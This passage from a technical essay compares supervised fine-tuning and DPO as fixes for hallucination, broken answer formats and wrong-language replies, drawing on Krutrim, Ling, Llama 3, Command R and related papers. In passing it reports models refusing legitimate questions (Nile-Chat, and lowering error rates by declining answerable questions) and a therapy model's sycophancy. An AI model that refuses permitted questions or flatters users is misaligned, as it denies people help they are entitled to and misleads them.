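Krutrim's developers ran one controlled comparison, which tested the effect of continual pretraining. They applied the same small SFT dataset to a model with continual pretraining and one without, and human graders clearly preferred the first model's answers. To test the factual round the same way, they would need to take the model after the first SFT round, give the factual round to one of two copies, and run identical DPO on both. They would measure false answers in each copy before and after DPO.

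The measurement after DPO is essential because the better SFT model may not be the better starting point for DPO, as in the SFT experiments on Zephyr's data. In *Research in the Wild*, a set of slides on developing open models, Geng and Lambert (2026) also describe an SFT model that scored worse than another before DPO but was much better after both went through it.

A convenient way to express the benefit is as a ratio of odds,

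$$R=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

where $p_1$ is the rate of false answers with the factual round and $p_0$ the rate without it. If DPO multiplies the odds of a false answer by the same factor in both copies, $R$ stays the same and the benefit survives in full. If $R$ moves toward 1, DPO is erasing the benefit. For the biographies in the Llama 2 70B experiment, with false facts in place of false answers, $R$ moved only from about 0.82 after SFT to 0.85 after DPO.

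A third copy should get an extra SFT round of the same length on ordinary data, to separate the effect of the factual examples' content from the effect of additional training. All copies should also receive the same retrieved passages, including some that lack the answer, so that a change in the search engine isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

Training both copies on the same preference pairs keeps the data identical, but those pairs may suit one copy better than the other. If each copy generates its own pairs, as in the Llama 2 70B experiment, the DPO data differ. Running the test both ways would show how much the choice of pairs matters.

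Refusals and answer length should be measured separately from errors. A model can lower its error rate by declining questions it could have answered, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, lists excessive refusal among the risks of fine-tuning. Geng and Lambert recall a model that did better on hallucination tests while seeming to hallucinate more in use, apparently because of a length bias. It also takes about 1,000 questions per model to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 7.5% by two standard errors, assuming independent samples.

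### Krutrim-2 and the company's plans

Krutrim trained Krutrim-2 between December 2024 and January 2025, using the usual sequence of SFT and then DPO. The SFT data covered knowledge recall, mathematics, reasoning, programming, safety and creative writing, and the DPO data targeted helpfulness, safety and reasoning. The gains over Krutrim-1 are large, but the new model is also bigger and has different pretraining, so they don't show what the broader SFT contributed. On the model's download page, Krutrim still warns of inaccurate answers and of replies in a different language from the prompt.

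When Krutrim announced its new model, it said that the old one, Krutrim-1, had tended toward confirmation bias and had sometimes claimed that other AI companies had built it. Krutrim blamed synthetic text in the web data and the model's small capacity. Yet the first SFT round had included a task on the model's identity, and the factual round had targeted false premises. It is unclear whether every version of Krutrim-1 went through the factual round, but targeted SFT examples did not reliably override what the model had learned in pretraining.

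At that point, the company said it planned to use reinforcement learning and did not mention plans for stricter SFT. In its announcement it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers, and on its download page it named RLHF.

Krutrim's researchers later built more careful supervised data. *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla et al., 2025) presents 22,500 SFT examples and 100,000 preference examples in ten Indian languages. A language model translated existing English examples or generated new ones, and human annotators then corrected grammar and facts and adapted the content to India. The categories include mathematics, programming, translation and following instructions, with constraints such as "respond in json format".

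However, about 97% of the SFT examples have at most a minimal format constraint, and only 0.56%, or about 126 examples, combine several. The researchers describe the set as unfinished.

The pilot experiment by Rachamalla and colleagues tested only the preference data, leaving the effect of the SFT data untested. After DPO on the preference data, Krutrim-2 won or drew against its earlier version in 60.4% of comparisons and lost in 29.9%, and both versions did badly in the rest. Because the 60.4% combines wins with draws, the new version could have lost more often than it won, if more than about half of that figure were draws. Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026) reports that the company shifted money and staff toward cloud services in late 2025, which makes a follow-up from it less likely.

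### Where other developers made the repair

Other open models for languages besides English have shown similar mixes of faults. Their developers mostly tried to fix them with preference learning, and none of those discussed below proposed stricter SFT as a remedy for hallucination, format errors and wrong-language answers together.

*Nile-Chat* (2025) describes models for Egyptian Arabic. After SFT, human evaluators found that the model refused legitimate questions and mixed English into its answers even when the prompt was entirely in Arabic. To reduce the refusals, the developers used DPO pairs that preferred the dataset's original answer to the SFT model's own. They also found mixed-language answers in their SFT data, which were probably the source of the language mixing, and had Anthropic's Claude rewrite them.

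In *Sunflower*, a 2025 project for African languages, the model translated well after SFT, but as a chat assistant it hallucinated and got stuck in endless loops. About three quarters of the SFT examples were translations, so the model had seen relatively little conversation. *Sunflower* reports that DPO with an added supervised loss trained more stably than plain DPO and gave subjectively better results. Prototypes also kept referring to earlier questions after the user had changed the subject. The developers addressed this narrower fault with SFT, using conversations made by joining unrelated instructions.

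Preference learning corrects a fault only when the preference pairs contrast answers that have it with answers that don't. In the Finnish project described in *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), DPO on English pairs raised the model's English IFEval score by about three points but did not make it answer in Finnish more often. The developers suggest this was because both answers in each pair were in the same language. Preference learning can also introduce faults. For the Portuguese model in *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), a first round of DPO improved overall performance but lowered scores in mathematics and instruction following. The developers suspected that their reward model gave higher scores to answers that ignored the prompt's constraints, and they responded with new preference pairs for the weak areas.

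The closest match to a supervised round for format is Sarvam-Translate, a translation model for India's 22 official languages. According to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*, the developers fine-tuned the model first on a large, varied set of translations, then on a smaller, carefully selected set with many document formats to teach it to preserve structure. In a sample containing a C++ program, the translation preserves the syntax. But the developers started from a model that Google had already tuned for chat, and the account mentions no later preference learning that could have undone this training.

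The closest example of a later release with much more SFT comes from MiniCPM, a Chinese series of small models. Its developers warned that their DPO model, *MiniCPM 2B dpo bf16*, hallucinated more readily because it wrote longer answers. For *MiniCPM5 1B*, released in 2026, they used 400 billion tokens of SFT, followed by reinforcement learning and distillation from specialized models. Those last two steps still raised the average score in mathematics, programming and instruction following by about 16 points, so even SFT on that scale left considerable room for improvement.

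## Ling and Llama 3: broken answer formats in mathematics and code

Krutrim published no rate for format errors. These errors are especially harmful in mathematics and code, where a program often reads the answer and a correct solution in the wrong form scores zero.

In an invented example, a prompt asks for 15% of 80 and tells the model to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a common convention in mathematics tests. The reply "0.15 × 80 = 12, so the result is 12" is correct, but a grader that reads only the box finds nothing and gives it zero. Code can fail in the same way when a test program runs the whole reply:

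```
Here is the function you asked for:

def double(n):
    return 2 * n
```

The function works, but Python stops at the first line because an English sentence isn't valid code. A more lenient grader would extract the function, or take the last number in the mathematics reply, so the measured rate of format errors depends partly on the grader. Neither kind of grader checks the text before the final answer, so both would miss the unreadable reasoning that some reasoning models produce.

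Ant Group and Meta both ran into format problems in models that had already been through extensive SFT. Both responded by changing DPO.

### Ling's format round

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes Ling-Lite and Ling-Plus, open models with 16.8 and 290 billion parameters from the Chinese company Ant Group. The Ling team filtered its SFT data for correctness, keeping only code solutions that passed tests. For mathematics, it had language models translate solutions into Python to check the intermediate steps as well as the result.

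The team then ran DPO in repeated rounds, each time using the best model so far to produce new training data. During these rounds, it noticed that answers were poorly organized and did not follow formatting instructions. It published no format error rates for either SFT or DPO, so it is unclear how many errors DPO introduced and how many were already present after SFT.

To fix the problem, the team added a round of DPO on pairs of answers with identical reasoning and different formatting. The loss counted only the format-specific parts. In the notation used earlier, this amounts to replacing $h_\theta(x,y)$ with

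$$h^{F}_\theta(x,y)=\sum_{t\in F(y)}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $F(y)$ is the set of positions that hold format-specific tokens. If one answer boxes the 12 and the other leaves it in a sentence, the box counts toward the loss and the calculation does not. The team masked everything else so that DPO would not penalize valid reasoning in the rejected answer.

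| Mathematics benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After the format round |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 78.98 | 80.16 | 80.62 |
| CMATH | 94.72 | 95.26 | 95.63 |
| GaoKao | 51.65 | 57.14 | 63.74 |
| CN Middle School 24 | 59.41 | 70.30 | 73.27 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.30 | 43.41 | 44.89 |
| Minerva Math | 40.81 | 40.07 | 41.18 |

Ordinary DPO had already improved four of the six scores, so on those tests its benefits outweighed any harm from worse formatting. The format round then raised all six. Its largest gain was 6.6 points, on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam (GaoKao). The percentages fit a test of 91 questions, which would make the gain only six more correct answers, 58 instead of 52. On the 272 problems of Minerva Math, the number of correct answers fell by two after DPO and then rose by three after the format round.

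The Ling team attributes the gains to fewer penalties for bad formatting. This is plausible, because a model can learn little mathematics from pairs with identical reasoning. But the team did not report the effect of another round of ordinary DPO, or of SFT on well-formatted answers. The format round is good evidence that preference learning can repair formatting, but without those comparisons it does not show that more SFT would have failed.

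### How DPO can make a preferred answer less likely

One reason formatting can get worse during DPO lies in the loss itself. For a single pair, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)])$. Training starts with the model equal to the reference model, so both terms are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the preferred answer has changed by −2 and that of the rejected answer by −6. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is now

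$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times[-2-(-6)]\big)=-\log\sigma(0.4)\approx 0.513$$

The loss has fallen even though the preferred answer is about seven times less likely than before ($e^{2}\approx 7.4$) and the rejected one about 400 times less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. Some may be good variants of the preferred answer, while others may lack the box or never end, and DPO has no data for telling them apart.

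Such drops are common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports an experiment in which one epoch of DPO on about 93,000 pairs of summaries made many of the preferred summaries much less likely under Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The damage depends on where in the answer the log-probability drops. If a drop of 2 is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token loses about 1% of its probability, too little to notice. If it all falls on the token that opens the box, that token's probability can go from 95% to 13%. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that the drops are concentrated. After DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the log-probability of most tokens had risen or fallen by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in an answer had typically lost about 10, which divides its probability by about 22,000.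 They suspect that the drops are largest for tokens the model already gave a low probability.

If that is right, thorough SFT on a format gives it some protection. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues note in *GAW-PO* (2026) that training pushes directly on a token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A format marker with a probability of 99.9% therefore gets one hundredth of the push that a marker at 90% gets. The protection is incomplete, because training on other tokens changes the same weights, and the push grows once the marker's probability starts to fall.

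### Conflicting signals on shared tokens

The direction in which DPO moves the weights for one pair is

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\right]$$

where $m=\beta[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)]$. Every token of the preferred answer enters with a plus sign and every token of the rejected answer with a minus sign, whether or not it had anything to do with the preference.

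Suppose two solutions are identical except that the preferred one boxes 12 and the rejected one boxes 14. Before the first difference, each token follows the same text in both solutions, so its two contributions to the DPO loss cancel. The closing brace and the marker that ends the answer come after the difference, so DPO raises their probability following "12" and lowers it following "14". Because the two texts are nearly identical and the network uses the same weights for both, these effects largely offset each other, but either can be stronger. The model may fail to end its answers if the downward effect is stronger, or end them too early if the upward effect is.

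*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports both symptoms. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO at $\beta=0.1$. When the special formatting tokens counted toward the DPO loss, the model could repeat text at the end of an answer or suddenly stop. The developers hypothesized that the conflict just described was the cause. Llama 3 became unreliable even though it had learned its chat template during SFT, unlike Zephyr without SFT, which had never learned the template and also failed to stop.

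One of Meta's two changes was to mask the header tokens, which identify a message's source and destination, and the termination tokens in both answers. DPO then gives no direct signal about these tokens, and the model mostly keeps what it learned in SFT. Ling did the opposite, masking everything except the format tokens. The two choices are compatible because Meta's tokens were common to both answers and carried no information about which was better, whereas the format was the only difference between the answers in Ling's pairs.

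Meta also added a supervised loss on the preferred answers, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve their format and stop their probability from falling. The strength of this term depends on whether it is divided by the answer's length, which the Llama 3 report doesn't specify. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, DPO multiplies each token's gradient by 0.05. An undivided supervised loss multiplies the gradient of each preferred token by 0.2, four times as much. If the loss is divided by a length of 200 tokens, the coefficient is 0.001, one-fiftieth of DPO's. Ling's DPO also included a supervised loss, with a weight of 0.05, and the team still added its format round.

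The Llama 3 report does not compare scores with and without either change, so readers have to judge their effects from later experiments on other models.

### Tests of token masking

In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed about 50 of the most frequent token types from the DPO loss. These included words such as "the", punctuation, line breaks, and the asterisks and backticks that mark bold text and code. The tokens stayed in the model's context. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

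The result depends heavily on which tokens are masked. For the Llama model, masking 50 random token types left the score at 50.2%. Masking the 25 most frequent types gave 48.2%, and masking the top 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than ordinary DPO. This narrow optimum suggests that the mask needs tuning for each model. Saini and colleagues measured chat quality, not whether answers followed a requested format, so their result supports masking in general more than it supports Meta's reason for it.

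Masking every token that the two answers share seems to go too far. *TD-DPO* (2026), which aims to make a dialogue model for autism therapy less sycophantic, gives shared and differing tokens different weights. Setting the weight of all shared tokens to zero lowered the score on the paper's sycophancy benchmark from 92.3 to 87.9 and made the answers longer and more repetitive. Meta used its much narrower mask partly to prevent repetition.

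Dutulescu and colleagues reduce the penalty on useful tokens without removing it. Before training, they compute how the weights would have to change to make each token of a rejected answer more likely. They compare that change with the one that would make preferred answers more likely. If $s_t$ measures the agreement between the two, the token's weight in the loss is

$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

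So a correct line of arithmetic in a wrong solution tends to get a smaller penalty than the line with the mistake. The weights range from about 0.27 to 0.73, but a weaker overall penalty doesn't explain the results, because random or uniform weights with the same average did worse.

| OLMo 3 7B | After SFT | After ordinary DPO | After weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.7 | 68.7 | 70.4 |
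| HumanEval+ (programming) | 68.8 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.3 | 21.4 | 24.8 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 31.5 | 33.3 | 29.8 |

The weighting improved scores in mathematics and programming but lowered them on GPQA. Its advantage over ordinary DPO grew when the researchers optimized harder by lowering $\beta$. At $\beta=0.002$, ordinary DPO lost almost all of its performance, while the weighted version reached its best average score. Both versions started from the same SFT model, so the quality of that model does not explain the difference.

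### Keeping a supervised loss during DPO

The evidence for Meta's supervised loss is less favorable. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback, the preference data used for Zephyr, with and without a supervised loss term. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Starting model | Win rate before | After DPO | After DPO with supervised loss | Test change, DPO | Test change, with supervised loss |
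|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | 20.1% | −2.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | 4.1% | −3.3 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | 2.7% | −1.6 | −4.9 |

The supervised loss lowered the win rate in all three cases, and Llama and OLMo ended below where they started. It protected the test scores of two models but made OLMo's worse. Adding a supervised loss to DPO had a similar effect in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), where both alignment scores fell by about half (from 9.37 to 4.25 and from 16.77 to 8.45).

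A probable cause is where the preferred answers came from. Those in UltraFeedback come from a mixture of older models, and a supervised loss trains the model to imitate those answers even if its own are better. Extra SFT on preferred answers had also lowered scores for Zephyr and Olmo 3. Meta and the Ling team drew their preference data from their own recent models, so imitation was less likely to lower quality. The loss can also help a weaker starting model. In Rashidinejad and Tian's experiment, it improved a lightly tuned model's mathematics.

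Im and colleagues propose penalizing changes in the combined probability of the two answers instead. This lets the model shift probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one but discourages shifting it to answers outside the pair. With this version, which also adjusts for answer length, Llama's win rate rose to 25.0% and its test scores rose by 3.0 points on average.

Unlike these comparisons, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) counts format errors, on three tasks with exact output formats. Yuan first trained Qwen3.5-4B with SFT on 862 examples about company filings, then with a length-normalized form of DPO that included a supervised loss at a weight of 0.5. The results below are averages over eight runs.

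| Task | Required output | Correct after SFT | Correct after DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A record with three fields, in JSON | 97.50% | 96.95% |
| Tool call | A function name and its arguments, in JSON | 98.75% | 95.23% |
| Routing | One of five fixed labels | 93.75% | 63.59% |

The supervised loss kept the probability of the preferred answers nearly flat, as Meta intended, but routing still collapsed. The share of routing answers with an invalid form rose from 0.1% early in DPO to 19.6% midway, and was 10.6% at the end. The model kept the labels' style of capitals and underscores but invented new labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Valid but wrong labels were even more common, at 25.8% of final answers.

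The SFT data included routing labels, but none of the 647 preference pairs did, and about 70% of the pairs compared long pieces of analysis. A supervised loss on preferred answers can directly protect only the formats those answers use. InstructGPT had a similar weakness, since its KL penalty covered only the prompts in its reinforcement learning data. This can't be the complete explanation, because the extraction format survived even though it appeared in neither the SFT data nor the preference pairs. Yuan also didn't run a version without the supervised loss, so the loss may have limited the damage.

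A more targeted supervised loss may work better. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) study the extraction of structured records from text. They say that SFT teaches the model to write valid JSON and that most of the remaining errors are plausible but wrong labels or links. They therefore build preference pairs of valid answers that differ in only a few tokens. Ordinary DPO spreads its training signal over brackets and field names and can make the correct label less likely. Their method adds a supervised term only for important tokens on which the model has low confidence. On a set of scientific texts, it improved the scores for labels and links by 11.6% relative to SFT and beat the other DPO variants they tested.

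### Judges that prefer lists and bold text

The faults described so far come from the way DPO works and can occur even when every preference label is right. The labels can also favor a format for its own sake. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted how often formatting appeared in answers that people or GPT-4 had preferred and in those they had rejected. They also removed a given kind of formatting from answers and asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the versions with and without it.

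| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, share of preferred / rejected answers | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% | 0.7% / 0.6% |
| GPT-4, share of preferred / rejected answers | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chose the formatted version | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

People and GPT-4 both favored answers with bold text and lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only GPT-4 favored emojis. The counts for people are weaker evidence than the direct test, because an answer with a list may also have better content.

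A small amount of biased data is enough to pass on such a preference. A reward model trained on data without lists chose the version with a list 51% of the time. After the researchers added pairs that favored lists, which made up 0.7% of the data, it chose the list 77.5% of the time. DPO with biased reward models then made Llama 3 8B Instruct use even more lists and bold text.

SFT beforehand cannot remove this bias because it does not change the reward. GPT-4 Turbo's 75.75% preference for lists corresponds to a reward gap of 1.14. Even if SFT had cut the share of answers with lists to 1%, the final share under the reweighting formula would be 99.9% with $\beta=0.1$ and about 9% with $\beta=0.5$.

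The bias can also get into the SFT data. For Llama 3, Meta generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt and used a reward model to pick the one for SFT. In early rounds, Meta found too many emojis and exclamation points in the data and wrote rules to remove or change such examples. These rules clean the examples but don't change what the judges prefer. Ling's format round addressed the preferences directly, using pairs in which the better-formatted answer is marked as preferred.

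It is unknown how often this bias causes format errors. A list violates a request for a single paragraph, and asterisks around a value can stop a program from reading it, but Zhang and colleagues counted uses of formatting, not violations of requests. The invalid answers in Yuan's routing task were invented labels, unrelated to lists or bold text.

### Why there is less evidence on code

*Every FLOP Counts* says the DPO rounds covered programming as well as mathematics, but its results for the format round include no programming test. The Llama 3 report lists syntax errors and trouble following instructions among the main problems in its models' code. It doesn't give a rate for either problem, after SFT or after DPO.

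Meta addressed these problems by filtering its SFT data more strictly. Its developers generated about a million programming conversations and ran every solution through a syntax checker and tests. If a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, which corrected about 20% of the solutions. For ordinary programming answers, earlier versions of Llama 3 graded correctness and style, and the developers kept only answers with full marks on both. At first this lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many difficult problems. The developers then revised answers to the hardest problems until the answers passed.

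They could not check ordinary answers just by running them, because a good reply about code often mixes explanation with fragments. A user may want pseudocode, or a change to two lines of a long program, and neither runs on its own. In mathematics, the boxed answer is either present or missing. Programming benchmarks avoid this difficulty by requiring complete functions, but their results usually show only whether the tests passed. An English sentence above the code therefore counts as the same failure as a wrong algorithm, which is why Krutrim-1's zero on HumanEval is hard to interpret.

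Scoring the same answers both strictly and leniently would separate format errors from wrong answers. Yuan did this for the extraction task. At one point during DPO, accuracy was 61.6% under strict matching, which looked like a collapse, but 98.8% when the grader accepted "1" in place of "Item 1". Scoring code with and without extracting the program from the reply would similarly show how many failures are format errors. Neither Ant Group nor Meta reported such a pair of scores for its DPO changes.

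## Command R: multilingual supervised data and answers in the wrong language

Wrong-language answers are easier to count than broken code because software can identify the language of a sentence without running it or analyzing its meaning. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Cohere, which makes the Command R models, used this to compare training stages. The researchers made two versions of one pretrained model, one with SFT in English only and the other with SFT that included some examples in other languages, and then applied preference learning to both. Here, stricter supervised training means adding examples that target a known fault, answering in the wrong language.

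### How the benchmark counts

Language confusion takes three forms. A model may answer an Arabic question entirely in English, write some lines of the answer in English, or put a stray English word in an Arabic answer. In one sample, Command R wrote a Korean text about digital citizenship for schoolchildren and put the English word "would" in the middle of a sentence. When asked in Chinese about the uses of oil, Mixtral, a model from Mistral AI, started its answer in Chinese and finished in German.

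The Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages in two settings, monolingual and cross-lingual. The 2,600 monolingual prompts are written in the language the user expects in the answer. The other 4,500 prompts are in English but ask for an answer in another language, for instance with "Reply in Turkish". Some prompts come from public collections, and Cohere's annotators wrote the rest. Marchisio and colleagues left out requests for code, equations, lists and very short answers, because language identification works poorly on them. They also stopped every answer at 100 tokens, so the benchmark doesn't count later switches to the wrong language.

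They report two main measures. If $R$ is the set of all answers, $E_L$ the answers with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ those with at least one wrong-language word, then

$$\mathrm{LPR}=\frac{|R\setminus E_L|}{|R|},\qquad \mathrm{WPR}=\frac{|(R\setminus E_L)\setminus E_W|}{|R\setminus E_L|}$$

The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of answers with every line in the right language. A standard classifier, fastText, checks each line of more than four words. The word-level pass rate (WPR) is the share of answers without a stray foreign word, among those that pass the line-level check. For Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese, the word-level test looks for English dictionary words. For languages in the Latin alphabet, it looks only for characters from other scripts, so a Spanish answer with an English word would pass. The average WPRs below cover the six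 non-Latin-script languages.

Readers need both rates because a model that answers 99 of 100 Arabic questions in English and one entirely in Arabic has an LPR of 1% and a WPR of 100%.

### Llama before and after instruction tuning

Marchisio and colleagues compared pretrained models with the finished chat versions on monolingual prompts. The table gives the average line-level pass rate in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

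| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

Post-training made Llama much worse at staying in these languages and made Command R nearly perfect at it. The instruction-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 failed every Korean prompt. They did much better in some European languages, but Llama 3's pass rate ranged from 98.3% in Spanish to only 31.0% in German.

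Meta fixed most of this within a few months. Llama 3.1 70B has an average pass rate of 99.1% on the same six languages. When an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, however, its pass rate was only 51.5% for Korean and 59.4% for Japanese. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found the same contrast between the 8-billion-parameter models. Llama 3 often switched to English, while Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama 3 with multilingual instruction tuning had nearly perfect line-level pass rates.

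Marchisio and colleagues attribute Llama's collapse to English-centric instruction tuning. That is likely, but the comparison can't show which training stage caused the collapse, because the finished Llama models had gone through both SFT and preference learning.

### The Command R experiment

To separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning, the Cohere team trained two versions from the pretrained Command R. The English version used public English instruction data for SFT, then English preference data. The multilingual version added examples in other languages, mostly machine translations, to the English SFT data until they made up 10% of the mix. Half of its preference data was multilingual.

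| Training of the Command R base model | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual WPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 1.1% | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| English SFT | 77.8% | 78.3% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| English SFT, then English preference learning | 74.3% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3% | 78.2% | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| Multilingual SFT, then multilingual preference learning | 98.9% | 89.4% | 93.4% | 86.9% |
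| None, but five worked examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

On monolingual prompts, the choice of SFT data changed the line-level rate by 20.5 points. Preference learning changed it by only 3.5 points in the English version and 0.6 in the multilingual one. The 0.6-point change is too small to interpret, since five repeated runs of the finished Command R ranged from 98.3% to 98.8%. Nearly all the protection was therefore in place before preference learning, and a tenth of the data was enough to provide it.

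English SFT harmed some languages and helped others. The line-level rate fell from 94.9% to 54.1% in Arabic and from 94.8% to 68.0% in Russian, but it rose from 74.0% to 96.0% in Italian and from 68.1% to 82.0% in Chinese. The gains may have come from learning the task, since the base model often translated non-English instructions instead of carrying them out, and even English examples can teach a model to answer.

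Cohere did not report testing multilingual SFT followed by English-only preference learning, a combination that matters for judging the value of SFT. After English SFT, English preference learning raised the odds of a wrong-language line by a factor of about 1.2. If the factor were the same after multilingual SFT, the failure rate would rise from 1.7% to only about 2.1%. Krutrim's developers, however, saw abilities in underrepresented languages fade when their DPO data was unbalanced.

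The cross-lingual results were different. The base model almost never obeyed an instruction such as "Reply in French", and either kind of SFT raised the pass rate from 1.1% to about 78%. Multilingual examples gave no advantage at this stage. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that this is because the task requires following instructions written in English, which models can learn just as well from English data. Preference learning then raised the pass rate by another 7.4 points in the English version and 11.2 in the multilingual one.

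The version of Command R that Cohere released scored 68.1% on cross-lingual prompts, below all four of these experimental versions. It did worst on the long, complex prompts, at 39.0%. It also failed more often when the language request was part of a longer sentence, as in "Write an essay in Korean", than when it stood alone at the beginning or end of the prompt. An updated version from August 2024 reached 93.1%.

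### Stray words, sampling and temperature

Preference learning lowered the word-level pass rates of both versions, monolingual and cross-lingual. The monolingual rate fell from 96.2% to 90.9% in the English version and from 95.5% to 93.4% in the multilingual one. Every Russian answer from the multilingual version passed the line-level test before and after preference learning, but the share with a stray English word rose from 1.0% to 8.2%. That is only about seven more answers, since there were about 100 Russian prompts, but Korean results worsened similarly.

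Marchisio and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on research showing that DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair. If preference learning makes common English words less likely, rare tokens absent from the training data become relatively more likely. This doesn't fit their measurements very well. In these six languages the word test flags only English words, so making common English words less likely should have raised the pass rate. Longer answers can't explain much either, given the limit of 100 tokens, so the cause is still unknown.

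How the program picks each token also affects the number of stray words. A model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities,

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. Nucleus sampling then keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and draws the next token from that group, the nucleus.

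Marchisio and colleagues illustrate the risk with the text "the quick brown" and five possible next tokens: "fox", "dog", "cube", the Chinese word for fox, and "after". With $T=1$ and $p=0.75$, the nucleus contains the first four, and the Chinese word has a 16% chance of appearing. At $T=0.5$, the nucleus contains only the first three, so the Chinese word can't appear.

They then looked at 15 Chinese answers from Command R, five of which switched to English, at nine points in total. At those points the nucleus held 3.56 tokens on average and the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) was 1.23, compared with 1.61 tokens and 0.36 elsewhere. Nine switches is a small sample, but a larger test of temperature is consistent with this pattern. Raising $T$ from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered Command R's monolingual word-level pass rate from 96.3% to 86.5%, and the Japanese rate from 93.9%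 to 74.5%.

The line-level rate fell much less over the same range, from 98.6% to 96.8%, so unlucky sampling explains stray words better than whole answers in English. Llama 2's 6.0% came from a run at $T=0.3$, where the model rarely samples unlikely tokens, so English was probably its top-ranked continuation.

Stray words in the wrong language don't always come from random sampling. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on prompts chosen to provoke language confusion. Where a wrong-language token was among the candidates, it was the most likely token 56.74% of the time, so always taking the most likely token would not have prevented those switches. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time, so the program can usually block the wrong languages and still find a suitable word.

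With five question-and-answer examples in its prompt, none in the language under test, the base model matched or beat every trained version on all four measures. It evidently had the necessary language skills after pretraining, and English-only SFT made it less likely to use them. Adding examples to the prompt is less useful for a chat model, because a single example lowered the finished Command R's monolingual line-level rate from 98.6% to 68.3%.

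### Wrong-language answers as the rejected choice

Preference learning barely improved the line-level rate in Cohere's monolingual test, but the preference pairs may not have contrasted an answer in the right language with one in the wrong language. The Finnish project in the Krutrim section had the same limitation because both answers in each pair were in English. Other researchers have since deliberately put the wrong language into the rejected answer.

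Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, did this for Korean. They built about 10,000 training examples, each with a Korean prompt, a preferred answer in Korean and a rejected one in English. They suspected that SFT is a weak remedy because it raises the probability of the right tokens without directly penalizing mixed-language text. Their favored method was ORPO, which adds such a penalty to SFT:

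$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The SFT loss applies to the preferred answer $y_w$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on the rejected answer $y_l$. The odds of an answer are $q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The method uses no reference model.

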